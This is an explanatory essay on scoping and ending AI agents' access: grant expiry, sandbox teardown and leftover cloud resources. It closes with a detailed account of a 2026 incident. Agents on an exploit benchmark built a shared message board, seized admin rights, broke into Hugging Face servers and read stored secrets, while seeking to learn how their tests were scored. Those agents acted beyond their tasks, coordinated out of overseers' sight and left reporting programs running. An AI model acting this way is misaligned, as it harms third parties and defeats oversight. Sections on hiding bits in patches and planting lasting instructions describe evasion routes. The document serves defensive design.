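In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026), the length of a grant depends on how far the user trusts the agent. The user asks an authorisation server for a session key, a temporary secret, and states the agent's trust level. The server creates the key but returns only its identification number, which the user passes to the agent. The agent then requests the key from the server, which checks that the agent belongs to the right group and releases the key only once. To log in, the agent combines the key with a random number shown on the website, and the site accepts the result if it matches its own calculation.

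The agent's access has two time limits. A relative limit starts at the agent's first access, and an absolute limit sets a hard deadline. In Kim and Kim's example settings, a high-trust agent gets two hours within one day, a medium-trust agent gets one hour within twelve hours, and a low-trust agent gets five minutes within six hours. The relative limit doesn't run down before the agent starts work, and the absolute limit ends an unused grant within a day. But both limits depend on the agent's trust level, regardless of how long the job takes. A low-trust agent would have to log in four times to make a purchase that takes twenty minutes.

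*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, bases the limit on the stakes of the task. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only for the length of the immediate task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The framework also separates permission to do something from permission to pass it on, because an agent that is good at a task may be bad at judging which other agents are good at it. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly, or a monitor flags its behaviour, software cancels the active tokens along the whole chain. Because responsibility becomes more diffuse as chains grow, the paper suggests fixed points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything done further down the chain or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. It also sketches a token built on macaroons that could, for example, allow reading in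 a single project folder, but presents it as an illustration, not a finished protocol.

Ganesan puts the limits in a mandate, a statement that a person signs with a passkey, which is a device-held key used in place of a password. The mandate identifies the agent's own key and lists the services and actions it covers. It also specifies which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, when the mandate expires, and the minimum level of hardware protection for the agent's key. A child mandate must stay within its parent's services, actions and expiry, and may not lower the hardware requirement.

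Under this design, an agent in the cloud gets a key for one task, while an agent on a developer's machine keeps its key until the mandate expires or someone revokes it. Either key stops working early if an administrator ends it, the person's company login ends, a check of the agent's surroundings fails, or there is a break in the agent's signed activity log. Ganesan lets the person who signs the mandate choose its expiry date, so an engineer could set it a year ahead, and the mandate would then work much like "always allow".

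Payments are easier to limit because money has a natural unit. In AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user who is present sees the final checkout and approves it. If the user is not present, they approve limits in advance in an "open mandate", and the agent later signs a "closed mandate" for one specific purchase. An open payment mandate can set a budget, an amount range, approved payees, a date range, and rules for repeat purchases, according to a summary of version 0.2 by Eco, a payments company. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.

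For example, a company might let an agent make up to three purchases of log storage from one supplier before the end of December, each for no more than $60. The company can lose at most $180, however fast the agent works or however badly it misjudges the need. AP2 also ties each payment to a fingerprint of one checkout, so an agent can't use the authorisation for a different purchase. The DeepMind researchers agree that a mandate caps losses, but they point out that the protocol can't check the quality of the work, hold payment until someone has checked it, or recover money afterwards.

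### What should end the grant?

A grant can end when its time limit expires, when the task is complete, or when the circumstances that justified it change. The table compares these three endings for a billing agent that starts at 10:00, with a time limit that expires at 11:00.

| What happens | Clock | Completion of the task | Change of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes at 10:20 | Access lasts 40 minutes too long | Access ends at 10:20 | Access continues |
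| The job needs until 11:30 | Access ends partway through | Access lasts until 11:30 | Access continues |
| The agent crashes at 10:20 | Access ends at 11:00 | Access continues, since nothing reports completion | Access ends only if a monitor detects the crash |
| The engineer changes the instructions at 10:20 | Access ends at 11:00 | Access lasts until the old task is done | Access ends at 10:20 if the software detects the change |

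Like a lease, a time limit still works after a crash because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting back. But whoever sets the limit has to guess how long the task will take. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token can expire in the middle of a task, and that the renewal then gives the agent a new token without reconstructing what the old one was for. South gives the example of an agent that arranges equipment, accounts and benefits for a new employee over days or weeks, which is too long for any short time limit.

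A fast agent can do a lot before its authority expires, so South recommends limiting the number of operations as well as the time. Ding and colleagues cite a formal result that limits the number of unauthorised operations, so the damage before a cancellation takes effect doesn't depend on the agent's speed. If the billing agent has 200 accounts to correct, a limit of 200 corrections is easy to set and stops a runaway loop at 200.

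Ending a grant when the task is complete fits the grant's purpose best, provided that completion can be detected reliably. Santos-Grueiro's monitor could rely on passing tests for this. The agent could request extra access that the rules already listed, but it couldn't write a new rule.

Much of what people ask agents to do has no such test. If the agent itself decides when it has finished, it controls how long its authority lasts. Even an agent that isn't trying to keep its access can hold it too long, because when asked to "clean up the billing code" it can always find one more thing to tidy. An agent that did want to keep its access would only have to leave one item open. An agent can also report success too early and lose its access before anyone has found the remaining fault.

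*Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore proposes that another party verify completion by inspecting the result, hiring an auditor, checking a cryptographic proof, or having several agents vote. Both sides would agree on the evidence, such as a signed test log, before work starts. The paper notes that A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepts a task marked "completed" without further checks. Verification takes little work for code with good tests and a lot for open-ended research, so completion is least dependable as a signal to end authority for the long, vague tasks that most need an alternative to a time limit.

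The person who writes the rule for "complete" may also get it wrong. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy.

Ending a delegation when circumstances change is closest to how people lend authority to each other. A colleague who hears that a customer has sued the company would stop editing that customer's account without waiting for a deadline. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists comparable events for software, including new instructions from the user, a change in how sensitive a record is, and corruption of the agent's context. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) applies the idea to chains of agents. Its rules can restrict what a downstream agent may do when a security event affects either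 that agent or the one that delegated to it, before anyone has revoked a credential.

Software reacts only to events that somebody has connected to it. If the engineer tells a colleague over lunch to leave the large accounts alone, no monitor will detect the change. Triggers that are too sensitive can also end access too early. If a false alarm cuts off the billing agent after it refunds a customer but before it records the refund, the books will be wrong and the agent will no longer have the access to fix them.

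A deadline, a test for completion and a list of cancelling events each fail in different cases, so it makes sense to use all three and end the grant as soon as one of them applies, at min(t_clock, t_done, t_event). The deadline then only needs to be a safe upper limit, because completion will usually end the grant sooner. If the agent needs more time, it requests a renewal. The engineer can judge that request only if it shows the state of the work, for example that the agent has corrected 140 of 200 accounts and which 60 remain.

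## What do destroying the sandbox and expiring its resources remove?

Ending a grant stops the billing agent from doing anything more, but it doesn't remove what the agent stored on the computer where it worked, which might include downloaded logs, a copy of some customer records and a half-finished script. Engineers deal with this by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and destroying the sandbox at the end of the run. This removes almost everything that stayed inside, but it doesn't undo changes the agent made elsewhere, and a useful agent usually has to make some.

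### Containers, microVMs and full virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the computer that hosts them. A container packages a program with the files it needs and hides the rest of the machine from it, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let code in one container take over the whole machine. A full virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware managed by a program called a hypervisor, so an attacker also has to break through the hypervisor. A microVM is a VM without most of the simulated devices, so it starts faster and uses less memory.

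*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find weaknesses), recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel because coding agents run arbitrary code by design. It rates gVisor, which handles a container's requests in a substitute kernel, as more secure than plain containers but potentially less secure than full virtualisation. Virtualisation adds some delay, but often little compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

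### The life of a disposable sandbox

A disposable sandbox starts from an image, a saved copy of a file system with the operating system and tools installed. Changes made during one run don't alter the image, so the next run doesn't inherit them. For the billing fix, the harness would start a fresh microVM, copy in the billing code and June's logs, and leave out the engineer's other projects.

OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, prepares a sandbox. Codex creates a container, fetches the code at the chosen branch or commit, and runs a set-up script that installs what the project needs. The script can use the internet and the user's stored secrets. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access before the model starts work. So the model can read untrusted text without access to the secrets, provided the script hasn't written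 them to disk. NVIDIA's red team applies similar reasoning to files, and would ideally allow reads from outside the project folder only while the sandbox is starting up.

The agent then edits code, installs packages, starts a test database and runs the tests, all on the sandbox's temporary disk. When it finishes, Codex shows the user an answer and a diff, a list of the changed lines. The user can turn the diff into a pull request, a proposal to merge the change. For agents that customers build themselves, OpenAI's platform publishes fixed copies of the files in an outputs folder at the end of each turn. The user can download these copies even after the sandbox has expired.

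Finally, a program outside the sandbox stops the microVM and discards its disk. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), which draws on a year of running an agent that maintains cloud systems, warns that any control within the agent's reach is one tool call away from being bypassed. A hijacked agent could edit a clean-up script inside the sandbox, and a crash could prevent the script from running. A timer outside the sandbox works in both cases, as does an expiring lease.

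### Isolation in space and isolation in time

Isolation in space limits what the agent can reach, such as which files it can read and which websites it can contact, while isolation in time limits how long its changes last. A sandbox can have one without the other. For example, a VM with no internet connection is isolated in space, but if nobody has rebuilt it for months, it isn't isolated in time. A container that lasts five minutes and can contact any website is isolated in time but hardly at all in space.

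NVIDIA's red team prioritizes restricting what an agent can reach and change over limiting how long its sandbox lasts. Its three mandatory controls block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project folder, and any change to the agent's configuration files, while managing the sandbox's lifetime is among the further recommended controls. The team's later experience fits that order. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports four recurring failures in the agents it assessed over six months, none of which concerns sandboxes lasting too long: missing access control, tools that allow arbitrary code execution, unrestricted outgoing connections, and secrets stored in plain text.

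A sandbox accumulates leftovers the longer engineers reuse it. Those listed by NVIDIA's red team include downloaded packages, generated scripts, cached credentials and code from earlier projects. The team accepts either creating a sandbox for each task or command, or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly for a VM. Scheduled rebuilding still leaves a good deal exposed. If an agent does n tasks between rebuilds, an attacker who breaks in during a randomly chosen task finds the leftovers of (n − 1)/2 earlier tasks on average. At ten tasks a day over a five-day week, that average is 24.5 tasks, compared with none if each task gets a new sandbox.

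Teleport, which sells access-control software, recommends hardware-level virtualisation and a time to live (TTL) on the agent's VM in *Secure Agent Environment*, so that untrusted code exists "not long enough for unintended side effects to take hold". That claim is too strong for an agent with an internet connection, which can upload a customer table in seconds. A TTL deals with slower problems, such as a malicious program that waits for the next user or a credential that someone finds weeks later.

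Destroying a sandbox removes only what stayed inside it. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns that an agent with unrestricted networking can post data, submit forms, and create accounts and records on other sites. By default, the agent's shell commands run without anyone's approval. Each session gets a fresh container, but accounts the agent created elsewhere would remain after that container is destroyed.

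### Expiry for resources outside the sandbox

Destroying the billing agent's microVM removes a test database that ran inside it. If the agent set up the database on the company's cloud account instead, the database keeps running with its copy of the customer records. Cloud servers, storage, user accounts and scheduled jobs also remain after the microVM is destroyed, so each needs its own expiry.

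The simplest method is a time-to-live (TTL) label. When the agent creates the database, the harness labels it with the task, the person responsible and an expiry time. The label doesn't delete anything itself, so the company also needs a clean-up program that regularly lists its resources and deletes the expired ones. Some services have automatic deletion built in. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, can delete a job a set number of seconds after it finishes, and cloud storage services can delete files older than a set age.

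A label requires somebody to guess how long the task will take. With a lease, the harness renews its claim on the database every few minutes while the run continues, and the clean-up program deletes the database once the renewals stop. The agent should not have permission to renew leases or edit labels, because a hijacked agent could use it to keep a server running indefinitely.

Automatic deletion sometimes destroys things that people need, such as a test database that a colleague has started using for a report. Netflix's Janitor Monkey, a clean-up program from the early 2010s, marked resources that looked unused and notified their owners before deleting them. This delay suits an idle server better than a copy of customer records, which stays exposed while the program waits for a reply.

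Whether a scheduled job needs its own expiry depends on where it runs. In cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tasks scheduled within a session disappear when the platform reclaims the VM, and the user has to ask for them again. A nightly job in a company's cloud scheduler would keep running until somebody deleted it.

Resources that nobody labelled soon outnumber the ones the clean-up program can handle. Suppose agents create r databases a day, each label lasts L days, and a fraction u of the databases never get a label. After t days, where t is at least L, the number still running is about

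r(1 − u)L + rut.

If the company creates 40 databases a day and labels 95% of them to expire after one day, it has about 218 databases after 90 days, of which 38 are labelled and 180 are unlabelled. Shorter labels would have little effect on the total because they reduce only the number of labelled databases.

Administrators can make the cloud provider reject requests that lack a label, although this doesn't work for every type of resource. A more thorough approach is to give each run its own container for cloud resources and delete that container afterwards. On Microsoft's Azure, for example, deleting a resource group deletes everything in it, labelled or not. Neither method removes an account that the agent opened on another company's website. The company running the agent needs either a record of what the agent created and somebody to close the account, or a network rule that blocks the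 agent from the site.

### Defaults on hosted agent platforms

The large platforms give each session or task its own sandbox, but they differ in what ends the sandbox and what they keep afterwards. *Use isolated sessions for agents*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), covers AgentCore Runtime, a service on which customers run their own agents. Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle* covers Vibe Code Web, the French AI company's coding agent, and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* covers the cloud version of Claude Code. The table gives the defaults that the companies documented in 2026.

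| Platform | Sandbox | What ends it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Runtime | One microVM per session | 15 idle minutes, or 8 hours in total | A session that can restart on a new microVM, plus any storage or memory the customer has set up |
| OpenAI hosted sandbox | One workspace per session | Deletion by the user, or possibly an hour without activity or keep-alive signals | Files from the outputs folder |
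| OpenAI Codex cloud | One container per task | The platform caches container state for up to 12 hours | The diff, any pull request, and the cache until it expires |
| Anthropic Claude Code cloud | A fresh VM per session | A period of inactivity | The conversation, pushed branches, and a snapshot of the set-up for about seven days |
| Mistral Vibe Code Web | One sandbox per session | Completion, an error, 24 hours in total, or 3 hours waiting for the user | Branches, commits, pull requests and the session history |

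These time limits are less strict than they look. AWS counts a session as active while the agent's own code reports background work, so a runaway agent could avoid the 15-minute limit by always reporting that it is busy. The eight-hour limit would still end the microVM, but the next request with the same session ID starts a new one that can run for up to eight more hours. The session stays valid until the customer deletes the runtime it belongs to. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes receive keep-alive signals between turns while they are connected, so a pause in the conversation doesn't by itself start the one-hour countdown.

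Customers can also choose longer lifetimes. AWS lets them change both limits. InfoQ (2026) reports that AgentCore can now run agents on ordinary cloud servers with a session TTL of up to fourteen days, for jobs that need more than eight hours, graphics processors or several agents on one machine. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sandboxes from a partner, Daytona, that customers of its agent-hosting service can pause and later restore with their full state. GitHub's coding agent starts a new environment for each task, by default on GitHub's machines, according to GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). A company that uses its own machines instead has to make sure that nothing is left on them between tasks.

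Platforms have also been moving the state of a run out of the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, many harnesses run in the same container as the agent's files, so a run dies when its container does. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness runs separately and records the session in an append-only log. This makes the agent more reliable because its work survives the loss of a container, but it also means that destroying the container no longer ends the run. Someone has to stop the session to end it, and the transcript remains until the customer deletes it.

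### What teardown clears and leaves

| What the run produced | State after teardown | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Local files, installed packages, running processes | Gone | Nothing more to do |
| A copied password or token | The copy is gone, but the credential still works | Expiry, or cancellation by the issuer |
| A server or database on the company's cloud account | Still running | An expiry label, a lease, or deletion by hand |
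| An account on an outside website | Still open | Closing it on that site |
| A branch or pull request | Still in the repository | Closing the request and deleting the branch |
| Merged code | Part of the product | A further change that reverses it, though the history keeps the old version |
| Sent messages and refunds | With the people who received them | Nothing, though a correction or a new charge can offset them |
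| Entries in a memory store | Available to later runs | Deleting the entry and any summaries or indexes built from it |
| The transcript | On the provider's servers | Deletion by the user or a retention limit |
| A shared cache | Possibly in other people's new sandboxes | A reset or expiry |
| Knowledge learned in training | In the weights of a later model | Retraining without the data |

Destroying the sandbox does not remove credentials copied out of it, so it matters which ones the agent can reach there. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* says the sandbox has access to the user's GitHub access token, and advises users to supply only test or low-privilege credentials and keep production secrets out. Anthropic's cloud sessions instead keep the real GitHub token outside the VM, behind a credential proxy.

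Session records may also outlast the machine. As of September 2025, AWS's *Session management* listed a 30-day TTL on session data for AgentCore's tools, even though the service shut down the microVM and wiped its memory when the session ended. Investigators need such records, but the records can contain the same customer data as the files that teardown destroyed.

Shared caches are easier to overlook. Codex runs the set-up script on the repository's main branch and saves the resulting container so that later tasks start faster. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the cache. If the team merges a change that adds a malicious package, the set-up script may install it, and colleagues' new containers will then include it. Removing the package from the code may not remove it from the cache, because Codex rebuilds the cache automatically when somebody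 changes the scripts, environment variables or secrets, but not on every code change. Unless somebody resets the cache or writes a maintenance script that removes the package, new containers may include it until the cache expires. Anthropic's snapshot lasts longer, about seven days, but contains only what the set-up script wrote, not packages the agent installs during a session.

Training is the slowest way for state to survive and the hardest to reverse. Depending on the customer's contract and settings, a developer may train a new model on a run's transcript long after the run ends. Deleting the transcript after that doesn't change the new model. A fact that appears in one transcript will probably leave little trace, but the model is much more likely to learn a procedure that recurs across thousands of runs. Researchers have proposed ways to remove specific knowledge from a trained model,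 but it is hard to confirm that the knowledge is gone and not just harder to elicit.

### Why the output channel lets state survive

An agent can't fix the billing fault without leaving something behind. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. Even a perfect solution would still let the program pass information to its caller. This matters a lot for a disposable agent, because the caller usually saves the result somewhere that later agents will read it.

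A code repository is the clearest case of something that outlasts the sandbox. Anthropic's fresh VM starts by copying the repository, including the agent's instruction file, any saved skills, and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments). Anthropic tells users who want their own configuration in cloud sessions to commit it to the repository. An attacker can use the same route to plant the kind of lasting instruction that Thakker warned about. If the engineer merges a line that a hijacked billing agent added to the instruction file, every later session will load it into a new sandbox.

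NVIDIA's red team therefore wants the operating system to block the agent from changing such files, even with the user's approval, so that only a person editing them directly can change them. This closes the most dangerous part of the channel, because hooks can run commands outside the sandbox. But later agents also read ordinary code comments, documentation and test data, and an agent that can't write those is not much use for programming. The red team's guidance doesn't cover inaccurate or manipulated output, which the team treats as the user's responsibility.

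Output can also trigger new activity automatically. Claude Code's auto-fix feature responds to failed tests and reviewers' comments on a pull request, and it may post replies through the user's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that some repositories run automation whenever somebody comments, including tools that deploy infrastructure. In such a repository, a reply could create cloud servers that remain after the session's VM is gone. Anthropic advises users to check their automation before enabling auto-fix, and to consider leaving it off where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

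Reviewing the output helps most when there is little of it. OpenAI's documentation includes an example in which an agent adds 10, 20 and 30 with its network access disabled and writes a small file containing the total, 60. A person can check that file at a glance, and there is almost nowhere in it to hide anything. The patch for the billing fault might change 300 lines, with many arbitrary choices of names and ordering. If the agent makes n independent choices, with kᵢ equally acceptable options for choice i, the patch can carry

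log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₙ

hidden bits. With two options each, 128 choices are enough to hide a 128-bit encryption key. An agent would rarely need anything so elaborate, since a plain comment in a long patch might also get past a tired reviewer.

Engineers can make it easier to trace what a run leaves behind after its sandbox is destroyed. Commits that Claude Code makes in a cloud session include a link to the session's transcript, unless the user turns this off. If an engineer finds a strange instruction in the repository weeks later, the team can use the link to identify the run that wrote it and look for anything else that run left behind.

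## Can agents that are shut down after each run still accumulate power together?

An agent can leave a comment in merged code or a file in a shared cache, where a later agent can find it after the first agent's sandbox is gone. One such leftover usually does little harm, but a company may run thousands of agents a day. If each adds a little to what the others left, together they could build up access that none could have gained alone.

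### Does accumulation need a lasting holder?

There is a simple argument that disposable agents can't accumulate power. Access, money or information gained today gives an agent power tomorrow only if that agent still exists to use it. If every agent starts with nothing and loses everything at shutdown, none ever has more than it can gather in one run, however many runs there are. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the agents want. Even an agent with the motives that the instrumental convergence argument predicts couldn't use what it gathered after shutdown.

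Even if an agent loses its power when it shuts down, others may still hold that power. Nurses on a hospital ward go home at the end of a shift, but the next shift continues treatment from the patients' charts. Agents could likewise continue earlier agents' work from any data store that outlasts them.

Agents that are shut down after each run can accumulate power together only if they can write somewhere that survives the run and what they store keeps working until another agent uses it. Teardown can remove the storage, and expiry can make its contents stop working. Later agents also have to find the store, use it and add to it. Agents that have never met can't agree on a place beforehand, but runs of one model have the same weights and often similar tasks, so an idea that occurs to one will probably occur to others. The economist Thomas Schelling reported in 1960 that people asked where they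 would meet a stranger in New York, with no chance to arrange it, tended to pick the same few spots. Copies of one model should find this easier than strangers do. The group can gain power without any agent wanting it to, as long as each finds the store useful for its own task and leaves something behind.

A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each round of runs adds an amount g to the store, and a fraction ρ of the store survives until the next round. After many rounds the store levels off at

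g / (1 − ρ).

With perfect clean-up (ρ = 0), the store never holds more than one round's gains, g. If 90% survives each round, it levels off at 10g. Agents that start with a fuller store may also gain more, say an extra b for every unit already there. The total then levels off only if ρ + b is less than 1, at g / (1 − ρ − b). With b = 0.3, the total levels off at 5g if clean-up leaves half the store, but grows without limit if clean-up leaves 80%. Partial clean-up can therefore limit the total, but only if it removes material faster than agents use it to gain more.

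### Eight weeks of notes on a shared service

OpenAI accidentally tested both sides of this argument in 2026. It was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a stated software flaw. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The models were the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI calls the research model highly persistent, meaning that it rarely gives up on a hard task, not that it keeps anything afterwards. Agents running on these models found one another and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

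Two accounts appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

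OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of events before and after those dates relies on what OpenAI said. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and they could not query the research model. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 July onwards, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It was one of the two models involved, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also say that they want companies to keep inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in editing.

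Each run had its own isolated container, as good practice recommends. But the agents needed software packages, which OpenAI supplied through one internal service, a copy of a product called Artifactory. Agents from different runs all used the same credential to access it.

On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. OpenAI describes the result as an improvised message board. The shared credential already let the agents write to the package service, so they didn't have to break into anything to create the board.

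By 26 May some agents had used the package service to reach the internet, relying partly on notes from the board. On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over the service and created accounts on it that would outlast their own runs. They kept control of the service until early July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* recounts that an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board in May. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The volume of traffic finally forced a response when it took the service down on 4 July.

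OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July it started a fresh copy, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators. According to OpenAI, the fresh copy contained none of the old messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents started a new board on 8 July, with the first message timed by OpenAI at 16:01 UTC, about 63 hours after the fresh service came online. The earliest runs in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined had begun at around 21:00 the evening before, so the agents in those tests took about 19 hours to start the board. In the spring, an agent wrote the first known file to the service on 20 April, and the first board appeared more than three weeks later. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, because the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents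 and many tasks that may have been impossible.

The new agents hadn't read the old board, so they may have got the idea from training. OpenAI says it trained the research model during the weeks when the first board was available. Its review of one training run found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply as training went on. The review also found that training had rewarded improvised collaboration.

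The other possibility is that any capable agent in the same position thinks of starting a board. The agent that founded the main board on 8 July didn't know that others had started one several hours earlier, and it appears to have worked out the idea from what it found on the service. Wijk and colleagues mention similar improvised boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. The evidence doesn't settle how much each explanation contributed. Under either explanation, the wipe removed the notes but not what produced them.

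### How the second board outlasted its authors

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The founder called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible and had asked the other agents for ideas. About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a compressed file of its findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer used a variation of the founder's name, and other agents treated it as the founder's successor.

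The successor became one of the board's main organisers. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. A project that one agent had begun thus continued under another with more time. Because the two overlapped, shutting down the founder alone would never have lost the work.

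Agents also used the board as a memory for themselves. Their containers sometimes reset without warning, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent work, so some agents kept backup copies of their notes on the board. After a reset, one agent found messages there that it could not remember sending.

Shortly before submitting their answers, some agents left small programs in their containers that reported to the board after the agents had stopped. Short lifetimes also made some agents more willing to take risks for the group, because an agent near the end of its run has less to lose. The successor assigned some agents to recruit others that had little budget left and persuade them to try experiments likely to ruin their own runs. One agent told to sacrifice its run reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

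Agents picked up habits from each other as well as files. On 10 July an agent that found the board too crowded set up a folder where others could leave it messages. About eight hours later another agent did the same, and within seven minutes a third had inspected that folder and copied the idea. On 13 July, after a mix-up over names, some agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. Wijk and colleagues saw signs that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the first wave's signing scheme, but they didn't investigate this because it fell outside the period they were studying.

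The clearest handover between agents that had no direct contact came on 19 July. Agents from a different internal model, related to OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, were running a separate evaluation when they found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. OpenAI notes that they didn't need a lasting foothold because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. Later that day, agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure read 956 stored secrets.

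| What lasted | When it began | What it outlasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first board | 12–13 May | The runs that wrote to it, for almost eight weeks | The fresh copy of the service on 6 July |
| Administrator accounts on the service | 26 June | The runs that created them | OpenAI taking the service offline on 5 July |
| The main board of July | 8 July | Its founder, its successor and the attack's main coordinators | OpenAI's clean-up on 20 July |
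| Access tokens valid for a year | 9 July | Probably the runs that requested them | The removal of the service after 20 July, at the latest |
| Key material left in the service | Probably 13 July | The runs that left it there | OpenAI's rebuilding work from 20 July |
| The research model's tendency to improvise boards | Training, by May | The wipe on 6 July | OpenAI's withdrawal of the model by 25 July |

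### Did shared tendencies hold the group together?

The reply to the persistence argument depends on agents thinking alike, and much of what Wijk and colleagues found is consistent with that assumption. Agents often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because similar models working on similar tasks already had most of the context. They rarely left the work to others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

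Because the agents thought alike, they also failed in similar ways. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but few changed what they did as a result. One refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, but none did. If the agents' judgements had been independent, a few of the 1,200 would very likely have raised the alarm. Runs of the same model share its blind spots, so adding agents adds much less oversight than adding people does.

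The agents wanted to pass their tests, a narrower motive than "accumulating power" suggests. Many believed that their task was impossible and that an automated check would catch cheating, and they hoped to learn how the check worked. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the scoring system, 66 a wider interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 helping other agents, with some agents giving several reasons. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely. In September OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the intrusion to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, and called it the most severe activity of this kind that the company had identified.

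Agents can accumulate access together without goals beyond their current task. The group built up lasting access even though most agents seem to have been concerned with their current tests, because what helped one agent stayed on the board for later agents.

Other findings suggest that shared tendencies are not the whole explanation. The agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and whether an agent took part depended heavily on its assigned task. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Even if all 198 were discussed, the remaining 7% would amount to only about 15 of the other 700 tasks. Agents with solvable tasks seem to have had little reason to seek out other agents.

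Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking OpenAI allowed an agent to do, and OpenAI had allowed some agents far more than its products offer. In preliminary tests after the incident, agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they worked with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Copies of one model share their tendencies, but which ones appear depends on the setting. Solvable tasks, shorter runs and clear instructions might have kept most agents off the board without any change to what outlasted a run.

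### What happened when runs ended?

If the persistence argument is right, ending agents should reduce what the group can do, and the events of 12 July are the best evidence that it does. At around 01:30 UTC, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had ended by early that day. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but think an outside process probably ended them before they could finish.

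It is unclear how much of the drop the shutdown caused. The attack had produced little that helped with the agents' tests, so the survivors had less reason to continue. On 13 July Hugging Face also withdrew the credentials the agents had been using, and the remaining agents lost their access. The group nevertheless remained active. The survivors regained administrator access to the package service on 13 July, and on 19 July new agents were still using what their predecessors had left.

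Coordinators are harder to replace than messages, at least for a while. Each had learned over many hours which agents were doing what, and the board recorded only part of this. Ending the coordinators therefore probably set the group back further than deleting an equal share of the messages would have. Some of the budgets that OpenAI allowed lasted for days, which made it possible for one agent to direct hundreds of others. An agent that is shut down after each run may run for five minutes or five days, and the coordinators came from the long runs.

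The wipe of 6 July gives similar evidence. It didn't stop agents from talking to each other, but it did set back their access. They first became administrators of the package service on 26 June and didn't do so again until the morning of 13 July, a little over a week after the fresh copy came online. OpenAI had also repaired the specific weakness, so the delay can't be credited to the wipe alone.

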